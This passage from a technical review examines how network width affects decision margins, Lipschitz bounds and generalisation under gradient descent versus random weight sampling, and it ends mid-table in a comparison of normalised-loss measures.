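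Telgarsky turned this into a theorem about gradient flow on both layers of a finite-width ReLU network with ordinary initial weights. If the width is at least (640·ln(n/δ)/γ)², where γ is now a kernel margin defined for both layers, the normalised margin eventually stays above γ²/4096. Lyu and Li had shown that a smoothed version of the margin doesn't fall, but their result allowed it to stay arbitrarily close to zero. The new guarantee rules out some poor end points. Telgarsky constructed data in which a single neuron shared by two bundles of examples, at least 135° apart, is a KKT point at every width. Above some width, gradient flow still ends with a larger margin than that solution.

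The existing proofs require much greater width to get close to the best margin. Telgarsky guaranteed a quarter of the best margin only for networks whose hidden weight vectors can change length but not direction, and whose width is at least 2·(4/γ*)^d·ln(r/δ), where γ* is the best margin and r is the number of neurons that attain it. For the parity task with 20 coordinates, using the lower bound above for γ*, the formula gives a required width of more than 10³⁴ neurons.

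Small experiments show the same mechanism at practical widths. Telgarsky trained networks with 16 and 256 hidden neurons on 64 examples of the 20-coordinate parity task. Consistently across runs, the weight vectors in the wider network turned less during training, and a few grew much longer than the rest. With more neurons available, training can strengthen those that already point in a useful direction.

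If training concentrates on a few useful directions, extra neurons eventually stop adding anything new. Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026) proved this in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* for infinitely wide two-layer networks trained with weight decay and slightly noisy SGD, and called it effective width collapse. As the noise goes to zero, the hidden weight vectors line up along at most 2P − 1 directions, where P is the number of ways a flat surface can split the training inputs into two groups. Ten points in a plane, with no three on a line, can be split in 46 ways, so the trained network is equivalent to one with at most 91 hidden neurons.

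They also proved a limit on how steep the trained function can be, which holds for any width. Its Lipschitz constant is at most 2(d + 2) plus 2/λ times the average squared target value, where λ is the strength of weight decay. For d = 2, λ = 0.1 and an average squared target of 1, the limit is 28.

This theorem is about regression, in which a network predicts numbers instead of classes, so there is no decision boundary and no margin. It also rules out very little in high dimensions. For 1,000 points in general position in 20 dimensions, 2P − 1 is more than 10⁴¹. In an experiment with 1,000 hidden neurons and two-dimensional inputs, the weights collapsed onto a small number of directions, so the collapse can happen in a finite network.

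### The law of robustness

The theorems so far concern the networks that training finds. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured that, whatever the training method, a two-layer network with m neurons that fits n noisy labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/m). Narrow networks would therefore have to be steep. Labels are noisy if the input doesn't fully determine them. A network that fits such labels has to match the random variation in individual examples as well as the overall pattern, and with few neurons it can do this only by changing its output sharply between nearby inputs.

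Bubeck and Sellke proved a general version in 2021, now called the law of robustness. For many kinds of model with p parameters of moderate size and inputs with d coordinates, the Lipschitz constant must be at least of order √(nd/p), up to logarithmic factors. A two-layer network has about md parameters, so the bound is again of order √(n/m). With 10,000 examples, √(n/m) is 10 for a network with 100 hidden neurons and 1 for a network with 10,000.

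If the labels are +1 and −1 and the network's output equals the label on every training example, a Lipschitz constant of L guarantees that each example is at least 1/L from the decision boundary. The law therefore limits this guaranteed distance to about √(m/n), and widening raises the limit. The actual distance can be larger than the guaranteed one. The law is also of little use for clean labels, because it applies only when the network fits the data better than the noise should allow.

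The proof by Bubeck and Sellke needed a limit on the size of the weights, and they showed that three-layer networks with huge weights can break the law. Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proved that two-layer ReLU networks can't. For inputs drawn at random from a sphere or a normal distribution, any such network that fits the noisy labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least order

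√( n / (m·ln(mnd)) ),

however large its weights are.

Earlier proofs covered the space of possible weights with a finite grid, which is impossible if the weights can be arbitrarily large. Shmalo covered the space of functions instead. Each ReLU neuron folds the function along a hyperplane, and folds on different hyperplanes can't cancel. Crossing a fold changes the slope by the size of that neuron's coefficient, and a function with Lipschitz constant L can't change its slope by more than 2L. So once neurons with the same fold are merged, a small Lipschitz constant limits every coefficient, however large the original weights were.

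A version of the theorem uses the number of distinct folds instead of the number of neurons. Copying neurons adds no folds, so it doesn't reduce the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. If training collapses a network of a million neurons onto 100 folds, the network has to be about as steep as one with 100 neurons.

Shmalo also showed that the law is close to the best possible when there are about two neurons per example. If the inputs have length 1 and no two have an inner product above 1/8 in absolute value, a network with 2n neurons can fit any labels between −1 and 1 on n examples with a Lipschitz constant below 5. Each pair of neurons produces a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 close to one example and is zero at all the others. For labels of ±1, an example has to move a distance of about 0.71 along the sphere before the output reaches zero, while the Lipschitz constant alone guarantees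 only 0.2.

It is unknown whether the logarithm is necessary, whether the law holds for smooth activations at every width, and whether networks much narrower than n can get down to √(n/m). Gradient descent also need not find the smooth networks that the law permits. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved that, for small numbers of nearly perpendicular examples, gradient flow ends with a boundary close to the data at any width. Extra neurons therefore make a distant boundary possible but do not ensure that training finds it.

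### Why the measurements disagree

Measurements on trained networks give mixed results. In 2023, Khromov and Singh trained networks of increasing width in a setting designed to produce double descent, where test error peaks near the width at which a network can barely fit the training data and falls again as the network gets wider. Their lower and upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant followed the same pattern, so beyond the peak, wider networks were smoother.

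A smaller Lipschitz constant means a larger guaranteed margin only if the output margin doesn't shrink by as large a factor. Cross-entropy training complicates this comparison because it keeps enlarging the scores. In the experiment described earlier, the largest gradient over the data grew a lot during training even at width 65,536. Khromov and Singh took this as evidence that the network had moved far from its starting point, but a linear model on fixed features also gets steeper as its weights grow, so the growth doesn't show that the features changed.

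Some of the disagreement is about parameterisation. *An Analysis of the Expressiveness of Deep Neural Network Architectures* reports that bounds on the Lipschitz constant of random networks rise polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, but the weights in that experiment have variance 1 at every width. An m × m random matrix whose entries have variance 1 has a spectral norm of about 2√m, whereas with variance 1/m the norm stays near 2. Multiplying a layer by a constant does not move the decision boundary, so growth caused by this choice of variance does not affect the geometric margin.

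*Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proves that the gradient of the loss near an input is at most of order √(mH) in a kernel-regime network with H layers of width m. This upper limit grows with width, but that doesn't show that the gradient itself grows, so the proof doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that wide networks are more sensitive. In the random networks that Dirksen and colleagues studied, the Lipschitz constant stops depending on width once the network is wide enough. Dividing the output by √m would also remove the growth from the limit without moving the decision boundary.

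The choice of norm and of which layers to widen also matters. In *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence*, Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) narrowed the third layer of a six-layer fully connected network from 100 neurons to 10. The product of the spectral norms rose, especially at the smallest widths, while the outputs of the narrowed layer varied in fewer directions. The generalisation gap didn't improve steadily. Yu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between the simpler representation, which helps generalisation, and the greater sensitivity, which hurts it.

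Narrowing one layer between two wide ones can raise the product of spectral norms before any training, so this may not be evidence that wider layers make a network less sensitive. If each weight starts with a variance of one over the number of inputs to its layer, as is common, the two matrices on either side of a 100-neuron layer have spectral norms whose product is about 4. If the layer has only 10 neurons, the product is about 5.5. Under the same rule, widening every hidden layer increases the first matrix's norm, so the product tends to rise with width. The product is only an upper bound on sensitivity, so neither effect necessarily changes the distance to the decision boundary.

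Differences in training explain the most direct conflict, which comes from networks under attack. Wu and colleagues trained 34-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10, at a base width and at 5 and 10 times that width. They used standard adversarial training and TRADES, which penalises any difference between the predictions on the original and the altered image. In both methods, a number λ sets how strongly the loss penalises sensitivity to attacks. The researchers then attacked the networks with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value.

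They defined perturbation stability as the share of test images whose predicted class the attack doesn't change, whether or not the prediction was right. At the same λ, wider networks were less stable. However, the geometric margin is defined only for correctly classified images, so the share of those that stayed correct under attack is more relevant. The last column gives this share, which is accuracy under attack divided by ordinary accuracy.

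| Training | Width | λ | Ordinary accuracy | Stability | Accuracy under attack | Correct images that stayed correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, same λ | 1 | 6 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% | 63% |
| | 5 | 6 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% | 64% |
| | 10 | 6 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% | 64% |
| TRADES, best λ for each width | 1 | 9 | 73.8% | 71.9% | 48.0% | 65% |
| | 5 | 12 | 81.6% | 72.0% | 55.6% | 68% |
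| | 10 | 18 | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% | 69% |
| Standard, same λ | 1 | 1 | 77.3% | 66.5% | 48.0% | 62% |
| | 5 | 1 | 85.8% | 62.2% | 50.9% | 59% |
| | 10 | 1 | 85.6% | 61.6% | 50.1% | 59% |

With TRADES at λ = 6, stability drops as the network widens, but the share of correctly classified images that survive the attack barely changes, from 63% in the narrow network to about 64% in the wide ones. If λ is tuned for each width, stability is the same at all three widths and this share rises from 65% to 69%. With standard adversarial training at a fixed λ, it falls from 62% to 59%. Wider networks can therefore have a slightly larger or slightly smaller margin at this attack size, depending on the training method and on whether the penalty is retuned.

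Wu and colleagues also estimated the local slope of the loss during TRADES training and found that it was generally larger in wider networks. That slope depends on both the network's confidence and the distance to the boundary. Because they trained the networks to resist attacks, the results don't show what widening does to the margin when gradient descent minimises only the ordinary loss.

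## What widening does under random sampling

Under gradient descent, extra width can enlarge the margin or leave it unchanged, depending on how training goes. Random sampling doesn't adjust weights to fit the data, so width can affect the result only by changing which networks are common among those that fit the training set. For small training sets, theory predicts that this effect soon levels off as width grows.

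### Guess and Check

Chiang et al. (2023) named random sampling Guess and Check in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*. The procedure repeatedly draws all the weights from a fixed probability distribution, called the prior, until a draw fits the training data.

Let q be the probability that one draw fits the training data, and let A be any set of networks, such as those with test accuracy above 90%. Guess and Check returns a network from A at draw t if the first t − 1 draws fail and draw t both fits and belongs to A. This has probability (1 − q)^(t−1) · P(fits and in A). Summing over all t gives P(fits and in A)/q, which is the probability that a network is in A given that it fits. Guess and Check is therefore equivalent to making one draw from the prior conditioned on fitting the training data. If one draw in 1,000 fits and one in 4,000 both fits and has test accuracy above 90%, the returned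 network has a 25% chance of exceeding 90% test accuracy, however long the search takes.

In a ReLU network without biases, rescaling a layer's weights by a positive factor does not change the predicted labels. Random sampling therefore gives the same results whether the prior draws that layer's weights between −1 and 1 or between −0.2 and 0.2. The scale matters a great deal for SGD. The equivalence under random sampling fails in networks with biases, because shrinking one layer makes the biases in later layers relatively larger. The shape of the weight distribution could also matter, though Peleg and Hein saw no major difference between uniform and normal weights.

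The expected number of draws is 1/q. Adding a training example multiplies q by the share of fitting networks that label the new example correctly. Averaged over new examples, that share is the test accuracy of the sampled networks. At 80% accuracy, each extra example multiplies the number of draws by about 1.25, and 30 extra examples by about 800. The number of draws therefore grows roughly exponentially with the number of examples as long as sampled networks make a fair number of mistakes.

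### The Gaussian-process limit

Consider a two-layer network with m hidden neurons,

f(x) = (1/√m) · [a₁·max(w₁·x, 0) + … + a_m·max(w_m·x, 0)],

with all weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The factor 1/√m does not affect the labels. For a fixed list of inputs, every neuron contributes an independent random list of numbers, and the network's outputs are the sum of these lists divided by √m. By the central limit theorem, the outputs approach a joint normal distribution as m grows. A random function whose values at any list of inputs are jointly normal is a Gaussian process. This one has mean zero, and its covariance at inputs x and z is

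K(x, z) = the average of max(w·x, 0) · max(w·z, 0) over random w,

which does not depend on m.

For two inputs at an angle θ, the formula gives a correlation of (sin θ + (π − θ)·cos θ)/π. Two normal variables with mean zero and correlation ρ have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. The table compares the wide network with a random flat boundary through the origin, which gives both inputs the same label with probability 1 − θ/π.

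| Angle between two inputs | Correlation of the outputs | Same label, very wide ReLU network | Same label, random flat boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.88 | 84% | 83% |
| 60° | 0.61 | 71% | 67% |
| 90° | 0.32 | 60% | 50% |

For a single pair of inputs, the limit is a good approximation even at modest widths. With 100 neurons, the figure for 90° differs from its limit by about 0.1 percentage points.

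If pixel values run from 0 to 1, two images are never more than 90° apart, so a random network tends to give them the same label. This makes mixed labels harder to fit with random networks than with independent guesses. For two images of opposite classes that are 60° apart, independent guesses get both labels right one time in four, while a very wide random ReLU network does so only about one time in seven.

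The same reasoning applies to a whole training set. At a new input, the average accuracy of the sampled networks is the probability that a random network labels all n training examples and the new input correctly, divided by the probability that it labels the training examples correctly. As m grows, both probabilities approach values that depend only on K and the labels, so the test accuracy of the sampled networks approaches a fixed number. In Peleg and Hein's experiments on images, width likewise left the accuracy of sampled networks mostly unchanged.

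In *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2020) trace the two-layer result to the 1990s and note that later work proved it for practically all architectures, including deep convolutional ones. In these cases the covariance depends on the architecture, but still not on the width.

The limit does not show how wide a network must be for a given training set. With 16 examples, both probabilities in the ratio may be around one in 65,000, and the error in the normal approximation must be a small fraction of that before the ratio is close to its limit. Larger training sets may therefore need much wider networks. The argument also does not show whether the limiting accuracy is good, or whether accuracy rises or falls as width increases.

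### Why random boundaries lie close to the data

A random flat boundary through the origin is the set of points where w·x = 0 for a random direction w. Its distance from an input x is ‖x‖ times the absolute cosine of the angle between w and x. In d dimensions this cosine is close to a normal variable with standard deviation 1/√d, so its absolute value has a median of about 0.67/√d. The median distance is therefore about 2.4% of ‖x‖ for an MNIST image (784 pixels) and 1.2% for a CIFAR-10 image (3,072 values).

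A random ReLU network is nonlinear, but near a typical input it behaves much like a linear classifier. Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* that, with probability approaching 1 as the input dimension d grows, following the gradient from any fixed input x changes the sign of the output within a distance of order ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The result requires every layer to be much narrower than the one before it, so it doesn't cover the wide networks discussed here.

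*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) removes most of that restriction. For a fixed number of layers, the width of the narrowest layer, counting the input, only has to exceed a power of the logarithm of the largest width. Hidden layers with d² or d³ neurons qualify if the input dimension d is large enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, a step of length at most a constant times ‖x‖·√(ln(1/δ)/d) along the gradient then changes the label of the input x. The constant grows exponentially with depth, and the theorem does not cover exponentially large widths.

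The proof also shows why width matters so little. In a network without added constants, f(x) equals ∇f(x)·x, where ∇f(x) is the gradient at x. For normally distributed weights, the gradient points in a uniformly random direction. The first-order distance |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ therefore has exactly the same distribution as the distance to a random flat boundary, at every width and depth. For 784-pixel inputs, its median is 2.4% of the input's length, whether the network has 50 neurons or 50,000. The harder part of the proof shows that the gradient hardly changes over so short a distance, so the real boundary is close to the first-order estimate.

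Other results show that the boundary is not much closer than this. De Palma and colleagues proved that in infinitely wide random networks the distance is, with high probability, at least of order ‖x‖/√d up to logarithmic factors, whatever the variances of the weights and biases. Dirksen and colleagues' width-independent Lipschitz bound gives a similar guarantee at finite width. With their scaling, the output at x is typically about as large as ‖x‖, so the guaranteed distance is of order ‖x‖/√(d·ln(eH)) for H hidden layers.

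These theorems describe random networks that have not been selected to fit the training data. Selecting those that fit does not necessarily move the boundary farther from the training inputs. Suppose 16 training inputs of length R in 784 dimensions are at right angles to one another, and consider random flat boundaries w·x = 0. The 16 values of w·x are then independent normal variables with mean zero. Requiring the right signs does not change the distribution of their sizes, so the distance from each training input to the boundary still has a median of 2.4% of R. The nearest of the 16 is typically at only 0.2% of R. The widest-margin boundary is R/√16, or 25% of R, from all of them, and gradient descent from zero weights moves straight towards it. Random sampling accepts any boundary that classifies the training inputs correctly, and few of those boundaries have a wide margin.

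De Palma and colleagues give a more general argument for labels that come from a random network with the same architecture and prior. Averaged over the labels such a network could produce, the distribution of sampled networks is the same as that of unconditioned random ones, so the distances are the same too. Real labels are more regular than these, and fitting them could favour somewhat larger margins.

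Training doesn't always produce a more distant boundary either. In De Palma and colleagues' 2020 experiments, residual networks trained to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones had boundaries about as far from the images as random networks did. Training on two groups of CIFAR-10 classes brought the boundary to about a third of the random networks' distance. The researchers measured distance as the sum of the absolute pixel changes. Their networks were larger and had far more training data than any that random sampling could fit.

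### A task where widening reduces sampling to chance

Alexander and colleagues proved that widening can destroy generalisation under random sampling. The task is to recover an unknown low-rank matrix from fewer measurements than it has entries. Each measurement multiplies the matrix entry by entry with a known matrix and adds up the products. Low rank makes the entries depend on one another. For example, if a 2 × 2 matrix of rank one has the first row (1, 2) and the second row starts with 3, the missing entry must be 6.

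The model is a product of weight matrices with inner width k, with or without an activation function between them. With two matrices and no activation, each entry of the product is a sum of k terms. At width 1, the product has rank one, so any sampled matrix that closely fits the three known entries has a missing entry near 6. At large widths, the entries are normal by the central limit theorem and also uncorrelated, so they are independent. Knowing three of them gives no information about the fourth, which is as likely to be near −6 as near 6.

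The theorem covers any fixed depth and activations with σ(−z) = −σ(z), such as tanh. Random sampling accepts a weight setting if its average squared error on the measurements is below a fixed threshold. The test error is the average squared error on measurement matrices at right angles to all the training matrices. As the width k grows, the probability that an accepted network has a test error below any given level approaches the probability for a single random draw made without the data. For normally distributed weights, the difference is at most a constant times 1/√k, so quadrupling the width halves the bound. The constant depends on the threshold and the task, and Alexander and colleagues do not give its value.

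Gradient descent can do much better. For two-layer networks without an activation function, an earlier theorem by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues guarantees a small test error with probability approaching 1 as the width grows. It requires suitable measurements, small steps and very small initial weights, whose variance must shrink at least as fast as k^(−13.5).

Alexander and colleagues tested this on 5 × 5 matrices of rank one with 15 random measurements. Such a matrix has nine degrees of freedom, so 15 measurements are typically enough to identify it. For each of eight trials per width, they drew 100 million weight settings and averaged the test errors of those that fitted the measurements. As the width increased, the test error of the sampled networks rose to that of a random draw. Gradient descent had a low error at every width, both with no activation and with tanh. With leaky ReLU, which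 the theorem does not cover, the error of the sampled networks again rose to that of a random draw, and gradient descent did worse than with the other two. The researchers could not test ordinary ReLU because it sets so many entries to zero that too few draws fitted.

Increasing depth had the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is close to rank one, so random sampling came closer to gradient descent as the researchers added layers.

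The result for width may not apply to image classifiers, for several reasons. The theorem's test inputs are at right angles to the training inputs, while a new photograph usually resembles some of the training photographs. In the Gaussian-process limit, fitting one image then still affects the prediction for the other, and two images 30° apart get the same label 84% of the time. The activation function also matters. With tanh, a very wide network's outputs at two perpendicular inputs are independent, but with ReLU their correlation is 0.32. Finally, the theorem concerns regression, which requires the right numbers, while a classifier needs only the right signs.

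### When random sampling generalises

Other theorems give conditions under which most networks that fit the data are accurate. They build on evidence that random networks favour simple functions. As Peleg and Hein recount, Pérez and colleagues observed this bias in deep networks in 2019, and Mingard and colleagues argued in 2021 that SGD behaves roughly like sampling from the prior conditioned on the data. The approximation used in the 2021 argument requires infinite width.

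Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved a version for finite networks. They assume that a narrow network, the teacher, assigns every label, and that a wider network, the student, fits those labels by random sampling. Let p be the probability that a random student computes the same function as the teacher. Such a student always fits, so the search takes at most about 1/p draws, and the result is one of about 1/p networks drawn without reference to the data. A network with a test error of at least ε fits n examples with probability at most e^(−εn). The chance that any of the 1/p networks is this bad and still fits is therefore at most about e^(−εn)/p. To keep the test error below ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

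n ≥ (ln(1/p) + 3·ln(2/δ))/ε.

A wide network can compute the same function as a narrow one under many settings of its weights, which puts a lower bound on p. Suppose every weight takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability. In a two-layer network with d inputs and no bias terms, a student of width m matches a teacher of width m* if m* of its neurons have the teacher's weights and the rest have an output weight of zero, whatever their incoming weights. Matching the teacher this way fixes d·m* + m weights, so ln(1/p) is at most (d·m* + m)·ln Q.

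The table applies this to 784 inputs, a teacher with 10 neurons, Q = 4, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. The last column gives the requirement from a standard bound based on the number of possible settings of the student's weights.

| Student width | Student weights | Examples needed, teacher bound | Examples needed, counting all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78,500 | 110,000 | 1.1 million |
| 1,000 | 785,000 | 123,000 | 10.9 million |
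| 10,000 | 7.85 million | 247,000 | 109 million |

Widening the student from 100 to 10,000 neurons multiplies its number of weights by 100 but the required number of examples by only 2.2. In ordinary deeper networks, the required number of examples includes the product of the student's and teacher's widths, so it grows faster as the student widens. Under these conditions, Buzaglo and colleagues also proved the volume hypothesis, that the share of inaccurate networks among those that fit the examples shrinks exponentially with the number of examples.

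The theorem depends on a narrow teacher network, and nobody has found one for real images. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the bound would match an error rate of 25% if a teacher with a twentieth of ResNet-50's channels and about 159,000 weights labelled every image correctly. The researchers could not check whether such a teacher exists.

With continuous weights, the probability of matching the teacher exactly is zero, so the argument needs a region of nearly equivalent networks. Buzaglo and colleagues established such a region only for two-layer networks, and only when the examples lie some distance from the teacher's boundaries. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) extended the result to ReLU networks of any depth with weights drawn uniformly between −M and M. They assume that a small network of width w and depth d closely approximates the true function, and build large networks of width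 W and depth D around it. The small network's weights may vary slightly. Strongly negative biases keep the extra neurons' outputs at zero, so those neurons' outgoing weights can take any value.

Each layer of the large network has about W² weights, of which only about wW are constrained. With w = 10 and W = 1,000, that is 1%. Madhow and Wang compare the volume of these good networks with the volume of bad ones that happen to fit, which shrinks like e^(−tn) for networks with an error of at least t. The good networks dominate once t is larger than about

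w·d·W·D / n,

leaving out logarithms and a factor that grows with the number of inputs and outputs. The error here is the share of new inputs at which the output misses the true value by more than a chosen tolerance. Madhow and Wang derive similar bounds for classification.

This bound is proportional to W, so doubling the width doubles the guaranteed limit on the error, and the bound does not show that widening helps. It improves only on bounds that count all the weights, which grow like W². The true error may fall, rise or stay the same as the network widens, as long as it remains below the limit. The limit is also far above 1 at ordinary sizes. For w = 10, d = D = 2, W = 1,000 and the 60,000 training images of MNIST, the formula with its logarithms gives more than 16, even before the factor for inputs and outputs. Wrong labels make the dependence on width worse, because if a share ε of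 the labels is wrong, the limit never falls below order W·ε.

These guarantees are compatible with the failure in matrix recovery. A rank-one matrix corresponds to a linear network of width 1, so a narrow network can represent the target in that task. But the guarantees require more examples as the network widens, while Alexander and colleagues increase the width with a fixed number of measurements. The amount of data relative to the width may therefore determine how well random sampling does. Pakman and colleagues found that the advantage of gradient-based training generally shrinks as the training set grows.

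## The experiment that widened networks under both procedures

Two groups compared random sampling with SGD on the same kind of small image task and drew opposite conclusions about width. Chiang et al. concluded that random sampling matches SGD and improves as networks widen, which would mean the benefit of width comes from the architecture. Peleg and Hein changed SGD's initial weights and the loss normalisation, and found that widening helps SGD a great deal but random sampling hardly at all.

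### Training without gradients

Chiang et al. trained networks with several methods that don't compute gradients. Their version of Guess and Check drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The network was LeNet, a small convolutional design from 1998, with more than 10,000 weights. Each task had two classes from MNIST or CIFAR-10 and between 2 and 32 training images. A network of this size can label all the training images correctly and still get 10,000 test images wrong, so a perfect fit doesn't guarantee any level of test accuracy.

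Chiang, Ni and colleagues used two other methods for larger training sets and more classes, where guessing takes too long. Pattern Search changes one weight at a time, and Random Greedy tries random changes to the best weights found so far. Both reached test accuracy similar to SGD's. They concede in *Loss landscape is all you need*, the slides for a talk about this work, that these results do not directly support the volume hypothesis. Both methods improve a single set of weights in small steps, so they may have an implicit bias of their own.

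The main evidence therefore comes from Guess and Check. The researchers sorted the networks into bins by weight-normalised loss and compared accuracies within each bin. Compared this way on two-class tasks, the sampled networks were much more accurate than linear models and about as accurate as networks trained by SGD. Their accuracy within a bin also rose with width. According to the slides, SGD would do much better without the bins, because most sampled networks have higher losses.

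A lower normalised loss indicates a larger margin, so comparing networks within bins holds the estimated margin roughly constant. Suppose that networks with a small margin have 80% test accuracy and those with a large margin have 95%, whichever procedure found them. If 95% of the sampled networks and 10% of the SGD-trained ones have a small margin, average accuracy is 80.8% for the sampled networks and 93.5% for the SGD-trained ones, even though the two procedures have the same accuracy within each bin. A match within bins would support the link from margin to accuracy. It can't show that SGD has no bias towards large margins, because comparing within bins removes the effect of that bias.

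### Where the volume hypothesis came from

The idea that good solutions take up most of the space is older than Guess and Check, and its meaning has changed. In *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, Wu, Zhu and E (2017) proposed that good minima have far larger basins of attraction than bad ones, where a minimum's basin of attraction is the set of starting weights from which gradient descent reaches it. They started networks from four distributions of random weights, and every run reached a good solution, with test accuracy of about 99% for LeNet on MNIST and between 79% and 85% for a residual network on CIFAR-10. To find bad minima, they had to add misleading data to the training set.

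In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) tried to measure the volumes of the basins around solutions. They trained some networks on the usual loss and others on that loss plus a term that rewarded wrong answers on other images from the same source. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, both reached 100% training accuracy, but test accuracy was 97.1% with the usual loss and 28.2% with the altered one. They defined the basin around each solution as the nearby weights with a loss below 0.1, and measured its radius in 3,000 random directions. The basins of the solutions with high test accuracy were larger in volume by at least 10,000 orders of magnitude.

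Such numbers are less extreme than they sound, because volume grows as the radius raised to the power of the number of weights. The residual network that Huang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has 269,722 weights, so a region that is 10% wider in every direction has about 10¹¹¹⁶⁵ times the volume. For the same reason, the longest of the 3,000 measured radii almost entirely determines the estimate. The ordering of good and bad solutions is more trustworthy than the size of the gap between them.

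Huang and colleagues connected these volumes to margins. A small random change to the weights moves the decision boundary slightly. If the boundary is far from the training data, the labels stay the same and the basin is wide, but if it runs close to many training points, some of them are mislabelled and the basin is narrow. In a two-dimensional example, the training points of a badly generalising network sat on small islands surrounded by the other class. On this view, a random search finds wide-margin networks because they are common. Huang and colleagues left open how to define volume when rescaling a network's weights doesn't change its predictions.

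Guess and Check avoids part of that difficulty by counting random draws of weights. It estimates what share of the weight settings that fit the training data also generalise well, under a chosen distribution of weights, wherever those settings lie. This share could be small even if gradient descent reaches a good solution from nearly every starting point.

### The design of the second experiment

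Peleg and Hein used LeNet, a fully connected network with five layers, and a small residual network with eight convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. To widen a network, they enlarged all its layers in proportion, except the last, which always has one neuron per class. The LeNet versions came from shrinking the original design:

| Width relative to the original | Filters in the two convolutional layers | Neurons in the two hidden fully connected layers | Weights for MNIST | Weights for CIFAR-10 |
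|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowest | 1 and 2 | 5 and 3 | 269 | 409 |
| 1/6 | 1 and 2 | 20 and 14 | 1,062 | 1,472 |
| 2/6 | 2 and 5 | 40 and 28 | 4,753 | 6,653 |
| 4/6 | 4 and 10 | 80 and 56 | 18,644 | 26,044 |
| 1 | 6 and 16 | 120 and 84 | 43,746 | 61,326 |

Even the narrowest network could fit every training set in the main experiments. These sets had up to 32 images for MNIST and 24 for CIFAR-10. Each task was to distinguish two classes, such as the digits 0 and 7 or photographs of birds and ships. The researchers tested each network on all the test images of its two classes, 2,008 in the case of 0 and 7.

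To plot accuracy against normalised loss, they collected 2,000 networks for each setting, all fitted to the same 16 images. A classifier that guessed at random would need about 131 million draws to fit all 16 images 2,000 times. To plot accuracy against training set size, they collected 100 networks for each setting and repeated this with four different sets of training images.

SGD trained each network for 60 passes through the data, two images at a time, at a constant learning rate. With 16 images, that is 480 steps. Peleg and Hein left out weight decay, altered copies of the images and other common aids to generalisation, so that any bias had to come from SGD. They discarded the few networks that made training errors.

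### Why large initial weights stopped SGD early

Chiang et al. started SGD from the same distribution that Guess and Check sampled, with weights between −1 and 1. Peleg and Hein repeated this with LeNet on 16 training images of 0 and 7. On the 2,008 test images, the average accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for random sampling. With smaller initial weights, SGD reached 96.3%. The accuracy of random sampling stayed about the same, since the scale of the weights hardly affects the labels that a random ReLU network predicts.

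The better runs included those with Kaiming initialisation, the usual choice in practice, which gives smaller weights to neurons with more inputs. In its common uniform version, a neuron with k inputs gets weights between −√(6/k) and √(6/k). In the full-size LeNet for MNIST, the neurons of the five layers have 25, 150, 256, 120 and 84 inputs, so the limits are between 0.15 and 0.49. Drawing the weights from −1 to 1 instead makes them larger by factors of 2.0, 5.0, 6.5, 4.5 and 3.7. Because these factors multiply, the class scores become about 1,100 times as large.

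With scores that large, an example has almost no effect on the cross-entropy gradient once the network classifies it correctly. As the output margin m grows, the loss falls at a rate of 1/(1 + e^m). This rate is about 0.5 at a margin of 0.02, but at a margin of 22, which is 1,100 times as large, it is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The gradient also contains the weights of the other layers, which make it a few hundred times larger, but that is far too little to compensate. Training therefore moves the boundary until the last training image is on the right side and then practically stops. Peleg and Hein confirmed this by plotting the size of the gradient during training.

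Stopping this early leaves the boundary close to the training images, much as in a randomly sampled network. The two procedures tied in runs where SGD had barely begun to enlarge the margin. The same problem affects the linear example with a large initial weight in the section on how gradient descent enlarges the margin.

Large initial weights can also stop much bigger networks from fitting their training data. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) reports that this happened to residual networks with 56 and 110 layers when SGD started from large weights and used 128 images at a time. A nine-layer network kept a training accuracy above 99% in the same conditions. LeNet did fit its training data from large weights, but further training stopped being useful just afterward.

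Once SGD started from suitable weights, its normalised losses were so much lower than those of the sampled networks that the bins hardly overlapped. To compare the two procedures at similar losses, Peleg and Hein stopped SGD after a single pass through the data. The SGD-trained networks still had higher average accuracy than sampled networks in the same bin, so the normalised loss doesn't capture all of the advantage SGD gains in that first pass.

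### How the normaliser reversed the effect of width

Peleg and Hein reproduced the finding that sampled networks in a fixed bin get more accurate as they widen, using the weight-normalised loss of Chiang et al., which divides by the Frobenius product. When they divided by the largest gradient over the data instead, the accuracy in a fixed bin fell with width. The networks and their test accuracies were the same in both cases, but the networks were assigned to bins differently.

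An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the sampled networks at each width fall into three equal groups with accuracies of 75%, 83% and 90%. Widening doesn't change these accuracies, so the average is 82.7% at both widths. The Frobenius product grows with width, so every margin divided by it shrinks. The margins divided by the largest gradient increase slightly.

| Group of sampled networks | Test accuracy | Margin ÷ Frobenius product, narrow | The same, wide | Margin ÷ largest gradient, narrow | The same, wide |
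|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least accurate third | 75% | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Middle third | 83% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
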